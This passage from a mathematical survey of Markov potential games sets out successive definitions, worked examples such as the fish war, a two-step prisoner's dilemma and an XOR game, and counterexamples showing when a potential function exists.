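for every pair of players. This is the four-cycle test for very small moves. The potential is then a line integral. One chooses a path ξ(z) from a fixed joint action to a, with z running from 0 to 1, and adds up the players' marginal gains along it:

φ(a) = ∫₀¹ Σ_i [ ∂u_i/∂a_i at ξ(z) ] · ξ_i′(z) dz.

Every path gives the same total, as with chains of separate moves. In a dynamic game, the integral must also cover changes in the state.

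A simpler sufficient condition in the same work is that each reward be the sum of a common term and a term that depends on neither the player's own action nor the state components that affect that player. This condition is too weak if the player can change the remaining state components, as in the coupled lakes of Dechert and his co-authors. Phosphorus flows from an upstream lake to a downstream one, and each community cares only about its own lake. The sum of the two payoffs meets the condition, but maximising it gives the cooperative solution, in which the upstream community limits its pollution to benefit the downstream one, which it has no reason to do when acting alone. The condition is sufficient if each player's actions affect only the state components that enter that player's own reward, as when each user of a network drains only their own battery.

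Valcarcel Macua, Zazo and Zazo extended the analysis in 2018 to random transitions and closed-loop policies, and called the games "Markov potential games". They assume that player i's policy belongs to a chosen family with parameters w_i, such as the shares in the fish war or the weights of a neural network. The game is a Markov potential game for that family if there is a function J with

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_i(s_t, w_i, w_−i) − r_i(s_t, v_i, w_−i) ) ] = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( J(s_t, w_i, w_−i) − J(s_t, v_i, w_−i) ) ]

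for every player i, every two parameter choices w_i and v_i, and every choice w_−i by the others. As written, both policies face the same states s_t, although a change of policy normally alters the later states as well. A definition in terms of values, from 2021, includes that effect explicitly.

Their proof does take the changing states into account. It requires J to have the same derivatives as each player's reward with respect to the state and to that player's own parameters:

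∂r_i/∂s = ∂J/∂s and ∂r_i/∂w_i = ∂J/∂w_i.

The difference J − r_i can then depend only on the other players' parameters. It is the same at every step, whichever states occur, so when player i deviates, player i's value and the expected discounted sum of J change by the same amount. Any parameters that maximise this sum therefore form an equilibrium, in the sense that no player gains by switching to another policy in the family.

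Since J is unknown at the outset, the authors replace these equations with symmetry conditions on the second derivatives of the rewards. These are easier to check but slightly too weak. Rewards of s and 2s pass, because all their second derivatives are zero, yet no J can have both 1 and 2 as its derivative with respect to s. One must also check that the players' first derivatives with respect to the state agree. If they do, the line integral gives

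J(s, w) = ∫₀¹ { [∂r/∂s] · η′(z) + Σ_i [∂r_i/∂w_i] · ξ_i′(z) } dz,

where η and ξ are paths that lead to s and w, the derivatives are taken along those paths, and ∂r/∂s is the derivative that all the rewards share. In the fish war the derivatives are 1/s, 1/w_1 and 1/w_2, and integrating them gives log s + log w_1 + log w_2. The general formula in the paper includes the state term once for each player, which would count the stock twice, but the worked example counts it once.

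For complicated policies, such as neural networks, the integral is hard to evaluate, so the paper also shows how to find J from the rewards. This requires each player's reward to equal J plus a remainder that does not depend on that player's own parameters or on the state components that enter that player's reward or policy. The paper names three cases: the remainder is zero, it depends only on the other players' parameters, as in the fish war, or the players' state components do not overlap.

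Their main application belongs to the third case. Four users transmit over a shared channel and drain their batteries as they do. User i transmits with power a_i over a channel of strength g_i, has battery level b_i, and receives

log( 1 + g_i a_i / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} g_j a_j) ) + c b_i.

The logarithm equals log(1 + Σ_j g_j a_j) − log(1 + Σ_{j≠i} g_j a_j), so log(1 + Σ_j g_j a_j) + c Σ_j b_j serves as J. The remainder contains only the other users' power and batteries. Each user's power depends only on their own battery, and no user can drain another's battery, so user i cannot change the remainder by deviating. If the users could see one another's batteries and respond to them, a deviation by user i could change it.

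A neural network trained on this control problem, without being given the rewards or transitions in advance, reached a value of 32.34. A benchmark that used full knowledge of the game reached 33.19, and the estimated upper bound was 34.90. Any gain from a unilateral deviation would raise the potential by the same amount, so by this estimate no user could gain more than about 2.6.

### Mguni's stochastic potential games

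Mguni objected that separate state components prevent players from responding to one another's situation. The objection applies to the third case but not to the fish war, where both countries respond to the same stock. He returned to the original idea of a stage potential in every state and added a condition called state transitivity:

r_i(s, a) − r_i(s′, a) = φ(s, a) − φ(s′, a)

for all players, joint actions and pairs of states. A change of state with the actions held fixed must therefore alter every player's reward by the same amount. Together, the two conditions make the dummy term d_i(a_−i) independent of the state. Mguni concluded that the discounted sum of φ is a potential for all closed-loop stationary policies, so that solving one Markov decision process gives an equilibrium in deterministic policies.

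The conclusion does not follow, because the others' actions may still depend on the state. Suppose player 1 chooses whether the next state is A or B, and player 2 decides at each step whether player 1 receives 1 or 0. Player 2 always receives 0. The function φ = 0 meets both of Mguni's conditions, and every policy profile maximises its sum. But if player 2 gives 1 only in state A and player 1 always chooses B, player 1 would gain by switching to A.

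Fonseca-Morales (2022), in *Deterministic Markov Nash Equilibria for Potential Discrete-Time Stochastic Games*, states the missing requirement. When a player changes the current action, the change in expected future φ must equal the change in that player's expected future reward. This holds if actions do not affect the transitions, as when the state is the weather, or if the dummy term takes the same value in every state once the others' policies are inserted. Since those policies may prescribe any actions in any state, the second condition in effect makes the dummy term a constant, so the players' rewards differ only by constants. Fonseca-Morales also gives a condition on the solution of the control problem alone, which is an equilibrium if each player's part of it also minimises that player's own expected future dummy costs.

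Linear-quadratic games, which have linear transitions and quadratic costs, show how strict the requirements for a potential can be. *Linear-quadratic discrete-time dynamic potential games* (Mazalov, Rettieva and Avrachenkov, 2017) identified a class of these games with a quadratic potential, in which countries or firms exploit a common stock. Guo and Zhang studied closed-loop policies in continuous time. They proved that if the players' controls satisfy a certain rank condition, a linear-quadratic game has a potential from every starting state only when all players have identical costs.

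## The definition by differences in value, 2021

The definitions attempted from 2006 to 2020 started from the immediate rewards, so they also had to restrict how a change of policy affects later states. In 2021, several groups placed the condition on the players' values instead. A value already accounts for a policy's effect on later states, so the definition needs no separate condition on the transitions. Leonardos and colleagues published such a definition for discounted games, and *Gradient play in stochastic games*, written in parallel, uses a stricter one. Song and colleagues then adapted the definition to episodic games, where it is easiest to state.

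### The condition term by term

An episodic Markov game is a Markov potential game if some function Φ assigns a number to each policy profile in such a way that

V_i(π_i, π_−i) − V_i(π′_i, π_−i) = Φ(π_i, π_−i) − Φ(π′_i, π_−i)

for every player i, every two policies π_i and π′_i of that player, and every choice π_−i of policies by the others.

The left side is the amount that player i gains by using π_i rather than π′_i. Both values cover rewards from the start state s₁ to the end of the episode, so they include the immediate rewards and the effects of moving through different states. The function Φ on the right side has no player index, so the same function must give the correct gain for every player.

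The other players' policies π_−i are the same in all four places, but their actions can differ because a deviation by player i can lead to different states, where those policies may prescribe other actions. In the fish war, a country that followed a rule and left more fish in the sea also increased the other country's catch. The potential must reproduce the net effect of such responses on the player who deviates.

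The equation must hold at every profile, including randomised ones and ones no sensible player would choose. It applies directly only when one player changes policy. If two players change, it can be applied to one change at a time. Φ then changes by the first player's gain from changing first plus the second player's gain from changing second. This total may be quite different from either player's overall gain.

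Φ depends on whole policies, and the condition does not involve stage games or stage potentials. Song and colleagues also require Φ to lie between 0 and some number Φ_max. This requirement is only a convention, because adding a constant to Φ does not change its differences.

### A two-step dilemma with a bonus

Two players first play the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with rewards of 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. If both cooperated, they move to a good state, where each receives 2.5 whatever they do. Otherwise they move to a bad state, where each receives 0. The game then ends. Dividing all the rewards by 5 would put them between 0 and 1, but the larger numbers are easier to read.

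Only the choice at the first step matters, so four deterministic profiles describe the game.

| First-step actions | V_1, V_2 | Φ | V_1 − Φ | V_2 − Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 5.5, 5.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| C, D | 0, 5 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| D, C | 5, 0 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| D, D | 1, 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 |

If player 1 defects from mutual cooperation, player 1's value falls from 5.5 to 5 and Φ falls from 2.5 to 2. If player 2 then defects, player 2's value rises from 0 to 1 and Φ rises from 2 to 3. The other two comparisons are the same with the players swapped.

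Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, because a lone defector loses 0.5. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a lone cooperator loses 1. Φ is highest at mutual defection, but if both players moved together from there to mutual cooperation, each would gain 4.5 and Φ would fall by 0.5.

The size of the bonus determines this ranking. With a bonus of b, the potential at mutual cooperation is b, and the other three entries stay the same. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once b reaches 2, when the bonus offsets the temptation to defect, but it maximises Φ only when b exceeds 3. Between 2 and 3, maximising Φ would therefore miss a good equilibrium. Φ is higher at mutual defection in this range because a player loses more by deviating alone from mutual defection than from mutual cooperation.

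### One start state or all of them

Leonardos and colleagues use the discounted form with stationary policies, and require the equation to hold from every start state s:

V_i(π_i, π_−i, s) − V_i(π′_i, π_−i, s) = Φ_s(π_i, π_−i) − Φ_s(π′_i, π_−i).

Each start state s has its own potential Φ_s, and these potentials may differ considerably. If the start state is drawn from a distribution ρ, the average of Φ_s over ρ, written Φ_ρ, is a potential for the players' average values.

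The episodic definition constrains only the total reward from s₁, so Song and colleagues describe it as slightly more general. Suppose a game contains a state in which the players would play matching pennies, but no policy profile leads there from s₁. The state does not affect any value from s₁, so a potential may still exist under the episodic definition. No potential can exist under the definition by Leonardos and colleagues, because play might start in that state.

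Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, also replace the separate potentials with a single one for a given distribution of start states. They point out that the players typically do not know Φ. It is a property of the whole game, and calculating it requires the rewards of all the players.

The stricter definition in *Gradient play in stochastic games* prescribes the form of Φ as well. There must be a function φ(s, a) of the state and joint action such that

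Φ_s(π) = E_π[ φ(s_0, a_0) + γ φ(s_1, a_1) + γ² φ(s_2, a_2) + … ], with s_0 = s.

The potential is then the value of a policy profile in a game where every player receives the reward φ. Alatur, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games*, adopt this form for a random start state. They note that it connects the definition to one-shot potential games, and that Leonardos and colleagues use a more general definition. Under this form, Φ also cannot exceed the largest absolute value of φ, divided by 1 − γ.

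| Source | Form of game | Where the equation must hold | Form of the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | episodic | from s₁ | any function of the profile |
| Alatur and colleagues (2023) | episodic | on average over start states | any function of the profile |
| Leonardos and colleagues | discounted | from every start state | any function of the profile, for each start state |
| *Gradient play in stochastic games* | discounted | from every start state | discounted sum of φ(s, a) |
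| Alatur and colleagues (2024) | discounted | on average over start states | discounted sum of φ(s, a) |

In an episodic game, requiring such a sum excludes nothing, as long as φ may vary with the step. We fix a default action for every player, take any profile π, and replace the players' choices at the last step, H, by the defaults, one state at a time. The choices in state s at step H affect each value in proportion to the probability of reaching s, which depends only on earlier steps. Φ therefore changes by this probability times an amount that depends only on what the players do in s. We define φ_H(s, a) as this amount when the players choose the joint action a, so for random choices the amount is the average of φ_H(s, a) over the joint actions. We then repeat this for each earlier step, keeping the defaults in place at all later steps. Φ(π) is thus the expected sum of φ_h(s_h, a_h) over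 the episode plus the value of Φ at the default profile, which is a constant.

In the two-step dilemma, one φ gives 2.5, 2, 2 and 3 for the four joint actions at the first step and 0 afterwards. Another φ gives 0, 2, 2 and 3 at the first step and 2.5 in the good state. Both produce the same Φ. A discounted game with stationary policies has no last step from which to start the argument, and changing the choices in a state also changes how often play returns to that state.

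### What the equation implies

As in a one-shot potential game, each player's value splits into the potential and a dummy term:

V_i(π) = Φ(π) + U_i(π_−i).

Here U_i is the dummy term of the whole game, which does not depend on player i's policy. Leonardos and colleagues prove that this split exists and note that a game is a Markov potential game if and only if it has such a split.

In the two-step dilemma, a player's dummy term is 3 if the other player cooperates and −2 if the other defects, as in the one-shot dilemma. Both players always receive the bonus together, so it goes entirely into Φ and doesn't affect the dummy terms. If a player defects from mutual cooperation, the defector gains 2 in the dilemma, both players lose the bonus of 2.5, and the other player's dummy term falls by 5. Φ includes the first two changes but not the third.

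The players' values and the potential also have matching derivatives. If player i slightly changes the probabilities of two actions in some state, V_i and Φ change at the same rate, because U_i does not depend on those probabilities. Suppose that player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Then

V_1 = 1 − p + 4q + 1.5pq,

V_2 = 1 − q + 4p + 1.5pq,

Φ = 3 − p − q + 1.5pq.

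The derivatives of V_1 and Φ with respect to p are both −1 + 1.5q. Their derivatives with respect to q differ by 5, the amount by which player 2's cooperation raises player 1's dummy term. A player who follows the slope of their own value therefore also follows the slope of Φ, and the algorithms described later rely on this. Leonardos and colleagues add that this holds for any differentiable parameterization of policies, not only for policies written as lists of probabilities.

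As with exact potentials in one-shot games, Φ is unique up to a constant, and one can construct it by adding up gains from unilateral deviations. Choose a reference profile π⁰ and set Φ(π⁰) = 0. Then switch the players from π⁰ to π in order, and add up what each gains at the moment of switching:

Φ(π) = Σ_i [ V_i(π_1, …, π_i, π⁰_{i+1}, …, π⁰_m) − V_i(π_1, …, π_{i−1}, π⁰_i, …, π⁰_m) ].

Each term is the difference between two values, which can be calculated with the Bellman equations. Anyone who knows the rewards and transitions of a Markov potential game can therefore find Φ at a given profile by calculating 2m values, without solving the game.

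The formula also gives a number for a game with no potential, but that number then depends on the order in which the players switch. In matching pennies, suppose both players switch from heads to tails. If the player who wants a match switches first, that player loses 2, and the other player then loses 2 by restoring the match, for a total of −4. If the other player switches first, each player gains 2, for a total of 4.

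Song and colleagues use the same chain of switches to bound the range of Φ. With rewards between 0 and 1, a value lies between 0 and H, so one player's switch changes Φ by at most H. At most m switches lead from one profile to any other, so Φ varies by at most mH. In the discounted form, the bound is m/(1 − γ).

The bound is exact for a game in which the players do not affect one another and each has two actions at every step, one worth 1 and the other worth 0 to that player alone. Φ is then the sum of all the values and ranges from 0 to mH. Often the range is much smaller. In the two-step dilemma, with rewards up to 5, the bound is 2 × 2 × 5 = 20, but Φ varies only between 2 and 3.

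### Closed paths of policies

The closed-path test also carries over from one-shot games, with policies in place of actions. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that in every Markov potential game, the gains of the players who change policy sum to zero along any closed path of policies. In the two-step dilemma, the gains sum to zero when player 1 defects from mutual cooperation (−0.5), player 2 defects (+1), player 1 returns to cooperation (−1), and player 2 returns to cooperation (+0.5).

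The paper uses the test only to show that a game has no potential. The converse also holds, as it does for one-shot games. If every closed path has sum zero, the formula for Φ gives the same number in every order, and Φ is a potential.

Even a small Markov game has infinitely many randomised policies, so one cannot check every closed path individually. For episodic games, checking deterministic policies is enough, as explained below.

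### Maxima of the potential

A profile that maximises Φ is a Nash equilibrium, for the same reason as in one-shot games. More generally, if Φ(π) is within ε of its maximum, no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone, so π is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The definition compares only Markov policies, but the conclusion also covers deviations that depend on the history of play, because a player gains nothing from using the history when the others play Markov policies.

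An equilibrium need not maximise Φ, as mutual cooperation shows in the two-step dilemma. That game has a third equilibrium, in which each player cooperates with probability 2/3. Each then expects about 3.67 whichever action they choose, much more than under mutual defection, but Φ is only about 2.33. Φ rises if both players become slightly more likely to cooperate or both become slightly less likely, and falls if one becomes more likely and the other less likely by the same amount.

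*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that this pattern holds in every discounted game in which every state has a positive chance of occurring and Φ is not constant. An equilibrium is strict if every deviation makes the player who deviates worse off. Strict equilibria are exactly the strict local maxima of Φ, the profiles where Φ is higher than at any nearby profile. An equilibrium in which every player gives every action a positive probability in every state is a saddle point, from which Φ rises in some directions.

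#### Deterministic equilibria

Every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in deterministic policies. There are finitely many deterministic profiles, so one has the highest Φ among them. Suppose some player could gain by deviating from it. The other players' policies are fixed, so this player faces a Markov decision process and has a deterministic best response. Switching to that response would give another deterministic profile with a higher Φ, which is impossible.

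In the discounted form, one applies this argument to Φ_ρ, where ρ gives every start state a positive probability. A Markov decision process has a deterministic policy that is best from every state. A player who could gain from any start state could therefore switch to this policy and gain on average. The resulting equilibrium is optimal for each player from every start state.

Leonardos and colleagues prove slightly more, that some deterministic profile maximises Φ over all profiles. They start from any profile that maximises Φ. If a player randomises, they replace that player's policy with a deterministic best response. The old policy was also a best response, so the player's value stays the same, and so does Φ. The new profile therefore also maximises Φ, though the other players' values may have changed. They repeat this step until no player randomises.

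The proof is shorter with the stricter definition. Φ is the value of a Markov decision process in which one decision maker chooses all the players' actions and receives φ. This process has a deterministic optimal policy, which assigns one joint action to each state. The players can carry it out without coordinating, because each takes their own part of the joint action. A randomised joint policy might require coordination.

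The result also gives a quick way to rule out a potential, because a game with no deterministic equilibrium is not a Markov potential game. A deterministic equilibrium may not exist, however, when the players' policies are restricted. Alatur and colleagues (2023) allow joint limits on the policies, such as a cap on the expected number of collisions in traffic. A profile that maximises Φ within the limits is still an equilibrium, in the sense that no player can gain by a deviation that respects them, but it may have to be randomised.

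In their example, two players share a reward of 3 if both choose action 1, 4 if both choose action 2, and 2 otherwise. The probability that both choose action 2 must not exceed one half. In the best permitted profile, each player chooses action 2 about 71% of the time, which gives an expected reward of about 3.09, compared with 3 for the best permitted deterministic profile. The replacement step fails here because each player would do better by always choosing action 2, but neither may do so while the other keeps choosing it 71% of the time.

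#### States that play never reaches

A potential defined only from s₁ does not constrain behaviour in states that play does not reach. In a variant of the two-step dilemma, both players receive the bonus in the good state only if player 1 accepts it. They still receive it together, so it still goes into Φ, and the maximum of Φ is still 3, at mutual defection. Mutual defection never leads to the good state, so Φ is 3 whether player 1's policy there is to accept the bonus or refuse it. A profile can therefore maximise Φ and be a Nash equilibrium even though it includes a plan to forgo 2.5 in the good state.

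Considering every start state removes this problem in the discounted form, where a stationary policy has one rule for each state, but not in an episodic game. A policy in an episodic game has a separate rule for each period and state, and some combinations of period and state may never occur under the equilibrium policies. *Private Markovian Equilibrium in Stackelberg Markov Games for Smart Grid Demand Response* (Huang, Mu and Chen, 2025) models electricity users who store power over a fixed number of periods. It defines a Markovian equilibrium by the users' values from the first period, for every possible start state. Ruling out bad plans for combinations that never occur would require comparing values from every period and state.

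### An episodic game as a one-shot game

In an episodic game, the step number never repeats, so each pair of step and state occurs at most once, which makes the link to one-shot games exact.

Suppose all the policies are fixed except player i's action probabilities in state s at step h. The probability of reaching s at step h depends only on earlier choices, and the expected reward after each action depends only on later ones. Every player's value is therefore affine in the probabilities π_{h,i}(a_i | s), meaning it is a constant plus a weighted sum of them. It is not affine in the whole policy, because the probability of a course of play is a product of probabilities from several steps.

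Player i could also make all the random choices in advance. Before the game starts, the player draws an action for every step and state according to the policy, writes the actions in a list, and then follows the list. Each list is one of the player's A_i^(SH) deterministic policies, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its entries. Since play uses each entry at most once, every course of play has the same probability as when the player randomises along the way. For any profile π,

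V_i(π) = Σ_d w_π(d) V_i(d),

where d runs over the deterministic profiles and w_π(d) is the probability that the players' lists together form d.

This is the expected payoff in a one-shot game whose actions are deterministic policies and whose payoffs are their values. If the one-shot game has an exact potential, the expected potential under w_π satisfies the definition for the Markov game, because exact potentials remain exact in expectation when players randomise independently. Conversely, a potential Φ for the Markov game, restricted to deterministic profiles, is an exact potential for the one-shot game. An episodic game is therefore a Markov potential game if and only if the one-shot game over its deterministic policies is an exact potential game.

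The results about one-shot games now apply directly. Checking the closed paths of four moves between deterministic policies is enough to decide whether a potential exists. The two-step dilemma has only one such path, so checking it is enough for all values of p and q. By Monderer and Shapley's theorem, every episodic Markov potential game is equivalent to a congestion game in which the players choose deterministic policies.

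The one-shot game is usually too large to write down. With three states, two steps and two actions, each player has 2⁶ = 64 deterministic policies, and Hino's shortened list for two players contains 63² = 3,969 equations. With ten states and ten steps, each player has 2¹⁰⁰ policies. Many of these policies differ only in states that play cannot reach, but one still normally has to use the form of the rewards and transitions to prove that a potential exists.

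### What changes with discounting

With discounting and stationary policies, play can return to the same state, and the player then draws a new action with the same probabilities. Drawing one action for each state in advance is no longer equivalent, because the player would repeat that action at every visit.

A game with one active state shows the difference. Each of two players chooses 0 or 1, and play continues in the same state only if both choose 0. Otherwise it ends, with no further rewards. Player 1 receives 1 − γ if both choose 0, receives 1 if player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 chooses 1, and receives nothing in the other two cases. Player 2 always receives nothing. If player 1 chooses 0 with probability x and player 2 with probability y, then

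V_1 = x(1 − γy) / (1 − γxy), V_2 = 0.

The deterministic policies pass the closed-path test. If player 1 always chooses 0, V_1 is 1 whether player 2 ends the game at once or keeps it going. Ending it gives player 1 a single reward of 1, and keeping it going gives a stream of rewards of 1 − γ, whose discounted sum is also 1. If player 1 always chooses 1, V_1 is 0. Switching between these policies therefore changes V_1 by the same amount whatever player 2 does, and player 2 is always indifferent.

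Now let γ = 0.5 and allow player 1 to toss a fair coin at every visit.

| Player 1's policy | V_1 if player 2 always chooses 1 | V_1 if player 2 always chooses 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin at every visit | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 |

At first, player 1 tosses the coin and player 2 always chooses 1. Player 1 switches to always choosing 0 and gains 1/2. Player 2 switches to always choosing 0 and gains nothing. Player 1 returns to the coin and loses 2/3. Player 2 returns to always choosing 1 and gains nothing. The gains and losses sum to −1/6 rather than 0, so the game has no exact potential.

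If player 1 tossed the coin once, before play, and kept to the result, V_1 would be 1/2 in both columns. The 1/3 arises because player 1 tosses again at each visit. To receive the whole stream of rewards, player 1 would have to choose 0 every time, but repeated tosses soon produce a 1.

In an undiscounted episodic version with two steps and the same rewards, checking the deterministic policies would be enough to show the problem. Player 1 could then choose 0 at the first step and 1 at the second. This policy is worth 1 if player 2 always chooses 1 and 0.5 if player 2 always chooses 0, whereas choosing 1 at both steps is worth 0 in either case. Player 1's gain from switching between the two policies depends on player 2, but player 2 has nothing to gain or lose, so the game fails the four-move test. A stationary policy cannot switch from 0 to 1 between steps in this way. In discounted games,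 checking the deterministic policies can therefore rule out a potential but cannot establish one.

The split into Φ and a dummy term, the agreement of derivatives and the existence of a deterministic equilibrium hold in both forms because they do not depend on the affine property. Discounting makes it harder to find out whether a potential exists. Leonardos and colleagues encounter the same denominator, 1 − γxy, in a game where both players want to coordinate and every stage game has a potential, but the whole game has no exact potential.

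## Stage games and the whole game

A Markov game can have a potential in every stage game and none as a whole. It can also have a potential as a whole although one of its stage games has none. When every stage game has a stage potential φ(s, a), each player's value splits, as before, into the expected total of φ and the expected total of the player's dummy terms. Write

D_i(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t d_i(s_t, a_−i,t) ]

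for the second total. In an episodic game, γ is 1 and the sum runs over H steps.

Player i's actions can change D_i by leading to a state with a different dummy term or to one where the other players' policies prescribe different actions. When they do, D_i is not a dummy term of the whole game.

This split also simplifies the closed-path test. The expected total of φ is the same function of the policy profile for every player, so its changes sum to zero along any chain of deviations that returns to its starting profile. The sum of the gains therefore equals the sum of the changes in D_i, where i is the player who deviates at each step.

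### Opposite preferences over states

Leonardos and colleagues give an example in which the immediate rewards depend only on the state. There are two states, 0 and 1, and in each of them two players choose action 0 or 1. Player 1 receives 2 in state 0, player 2 receives 2 in state 1, and each receives nothing in the other state. Therefore φ = 0 is a stage potential in both states, and the rewards consist entirely of dummy terms.

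The actions only determine the next state. Play stays in the same state if the players choose the same action and moves to the other state if they choose different ones. This rule is the logical operation "exclusive or", or XOR, which gives the game its name here. In a version with two steps that starts in state 0, only the first choice matters:

| First-step actions | Second state | V_1, V_2 |
|---|---|---|
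| 0, 0 or 1, 1 | 0 | 4, 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 2, 2 |

This is matching pennies. Suppose both players start with action 0. Player 1 switches to 1 and loses 2, player 2 switches to 1 and loses 2, player 1 returns to 0 and loses 2, and player 2 returns to 0 and loses 2. These changes sum to −8, so the game has no potential. It has no deterministic equilibrium either, because one player can always gain 2 by switching. In equilibrium both players toss a fair coin at the first step, and their values are 3 and 1.

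Leonardos and colleagues use the discounted, infinite-horizon version, which has the same conflict. If player 1's policy is deterministic, player 2 can always choose the action that leads to state 1 and then keep play there. If player 2's policy is deterministic, player 1 can keep play in state 0 in the same way. No pair of deterministic policies lets both players succeed, so again there is no deterministic equilibrium. Every Markov potential game has one, so this game is not a Markov potential game. The two rewards sum to 2 at every step, so the players' interests in the whole game are exactly opposed, even though they have no conflict in either stage game.

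### Dilemmas in which players remember

The second way to change a dummy term is to change what the other players do. In the multi-stage prisoner's dilemma in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, the rewards do not depend on the state. At every step, each player receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the other −3. The state is a signal of whether both players cooperated at the previous step, and it is correct with probability 1 − ε.

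Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 at that step, whatever the other player does. If φ is 0 at mutual cooperation, a player's dummy term is −1 when the other cooperates and −4 when the other defects. The dummy term is therefore 3 higher when the other cooperates, and through the signal a player's own actions can lead the other to do so.

The proof sets ε = 0, starts play in the state that signals cooperation, and uses three policies. A player may always defect, always cooperate, or cooperate conditionally, which means cooperating after a signal of mutual cooperation and defecting otherwise. The path starts with player 1 always defecting and player 2 cooperating conditionally.

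| Move | Gain of the player who moves |
|---|---|
| Player 1 switches to conditional cooperation | (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ) |
| Player 2 switches to always cooperating | 0 |
| Player 1 returns to always defecting | 1/(1 − γ) |
| Player 2 returns to conditional cooperation | γ/(1 − γ) |

The gains sum to 3γ/(1 − γ), so there is no potential. Only the first move changes the moving player's dummy term, D_i. By cooperating, player 1 keeps player 2 cooperating from the second step on, which raises player 1's dummy term by 3 at each of those steps. The paper describes all four gains as positive, but the second is zero and the first is positive only if γ exceeds 1/2. The proof still holds because it requires only a nonzero sum, and the sum is positive whenever γ is.

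The example refutes three conditions that might seem sufficient for a Markov potential game:

1. Every stage game has an exact potential.
2. A single function φ(s, a) matches every change in a player's reward when that player's action and the state change, separately or together.
3. The rewards do not depend on the state, and they have an exact potential.

The third condition implies the second, and the second implies the first. The multi-stage dilemma meets the third and therefore all three. The second condition is equivalent to the combination of stage potentials and state transitivity that Mguni proposed, and *Gradient play in stochastic games* notes that the example casts doubt on his propositions.

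It also contradicts a recent textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, which lists "separable rewards together with state-independent transitions" among the sufficient conditions. In their usual sense, these terms describe a class of games that includes the multi-stage dilemma and that Potters, Raghavan and Tijs studied through one-shot auxiliary games. They showed that the stochastic game has a deterministic equilibrium when the auxiliary game has a potential, but their result does not give a potential for the stochastic game.

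The multi-stage dilemma has deterministic equilibria, including one in which both players always defect. If ε = 0 and γ is at least 1/2, conditional cooperation by both players is another, since a player who defects gains 1 once and then loses 1 at every later step. In the simulations in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, with γ = 0.95, each player started from a partly cooperative policy and adjusted it along the gradient of their own value. About 48% of the runs reached the cooperative equilibrium when ε was 0.1, and about 77% when it was 0.01. Learning can therefore succeed here even though the game has no potential to guarantee it.

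#### Two rounds are enough

The effect can also occur in a finite game. Suppose two players play two rounds of the earlier dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no discounting. Both see the first round's actions before they play the second, so the second state records those actions.

Player 1 always defects in the second round but may cooperate or defect in the first. Player 2 defects in the first round, and in the second either defects again or copies player 1's first move. The values V_1, V_2 are:

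| Player 1's first move | Player 2 always defects | Player 2 defects, then copies |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 6 | 5, 5 |
| Defect | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Suppose both players begin by always defecting. Player 2 switches to copying player 1 and gains nothing, because player 1 only defects. Player 1 then cooperates in the first round and gains 3. Player 2 returns to always defecting and gains 1, and player 1 returns to defecting in the first round and gains 1. The gains from these four changes sum to 5.

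This is the difference between the dummy term's two values in this dilemma, 3 if the other player cooperates and −2 if the other player defects. When player 2 copies, player 1's first move determines which value player 1 receives in the second round. None of the other three moves changes a dummy term of the player who makes it.

If the players could not see the first round's actions, player 2 would have nothing to copy, and the sum of φ over the two rounds would be a potential even though the rewards are unchanged. Both players always defecting is an equilibrium in both versions, so the existence of a deterministic equilibrium is not evidence that a game has a potential.

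### Common interests without an exact potential

A game may also lack an exact potential when its players mostly want the same thing. Leonardos and colleagues show this with a version of the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. Their version has one active state. If both players choose action 0, they stay in that state and play again. Any other joint action moves them to a final state, where both receive a reward of 0 forever.

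| Joint action | Rewards | φ | Dummy term of player 1 | Dummy term of player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 5, 2 | 4 | 1 | −2 | active |
| 0, 1 | −1, −2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | final |
| 1, 0 | −5, −4 | −6 | 1 | 2 | final |
| 1, 1 | 1, 4 | 2 | −1 | 2 | final |

Let player 1 choose 0 with probability p and player 2 with probability q. The players remain in the active state for an expected discounted number of steps of 1/(1 − γpq). If φ(p, q) is the expected stage potential, their values are

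V_1 = [ φ(p, q) + 2q − 1 ] / (1 − γpq),

V_2 = [ φ(p, q) + 2 − 4p ] / (1 − γpq).

The terms 2q − 1 and 2 − 4p are the expected dummy terms, and each depends only on the other player's policy. But the denominator depends on both policies. Each player influences how long play stays in the active state, and so how many times the dummy term counts.

Suppose both players always choose 0. Player 1 switches to always choosing 1, and player 2 does the same. Player 1 then returns to 0, followed by player 2. Their gains from these four moves sum to −3γ/(1 − γ). When player 1 switches to 1, player 1 loses a dummy term of 1 at every later step, which reduces the sum by γ/(1 − γ). When player 2 returns to 0 and play continues, player 2 receives a dummy term of −2 at every later step, which reduces the sum by 2γ/(1 − γ). The other two moves do not change how long play lasts.

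#### Weighted and ordinal Markov potential games

Leonardos and colleagues suggest weaker potentials for such games, defined by analogy with one-shot games. A Markov game is a weighted Markov potential game if each player has a positive weight w_i such that

V_i(π_i, π_−i) − V_i(π′_i, π_−i) = w_i [ Φ(π_i, π_−i) − Φ(π′_i, π_−i) ]

for every unilateral deviation. (They put the weight on the other side, which defines the same class.) It is an ordinal Markov potential game if Φ rises under a unilateral deviation exactly when the deviating player's value rises. In the discounted form, both conditions must hold from every start state, with a potential for each. As in one-shot games, a maximum of either kind of potential is an equilibrium, here from the start state in question.

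The Battle of the Sexes has an ordinal potential. Its values can also be written as

V_1 = (6q − 1)(2p − 1) / (1 − γpq),

V_2 = (3p − 2)(4q − 2) / (1 − γpq),

and the derivative of each value with respect to the player's own probability is

∂V_1/∂p = (6q − 1)(2 − γq) / (1 − γpq)²,

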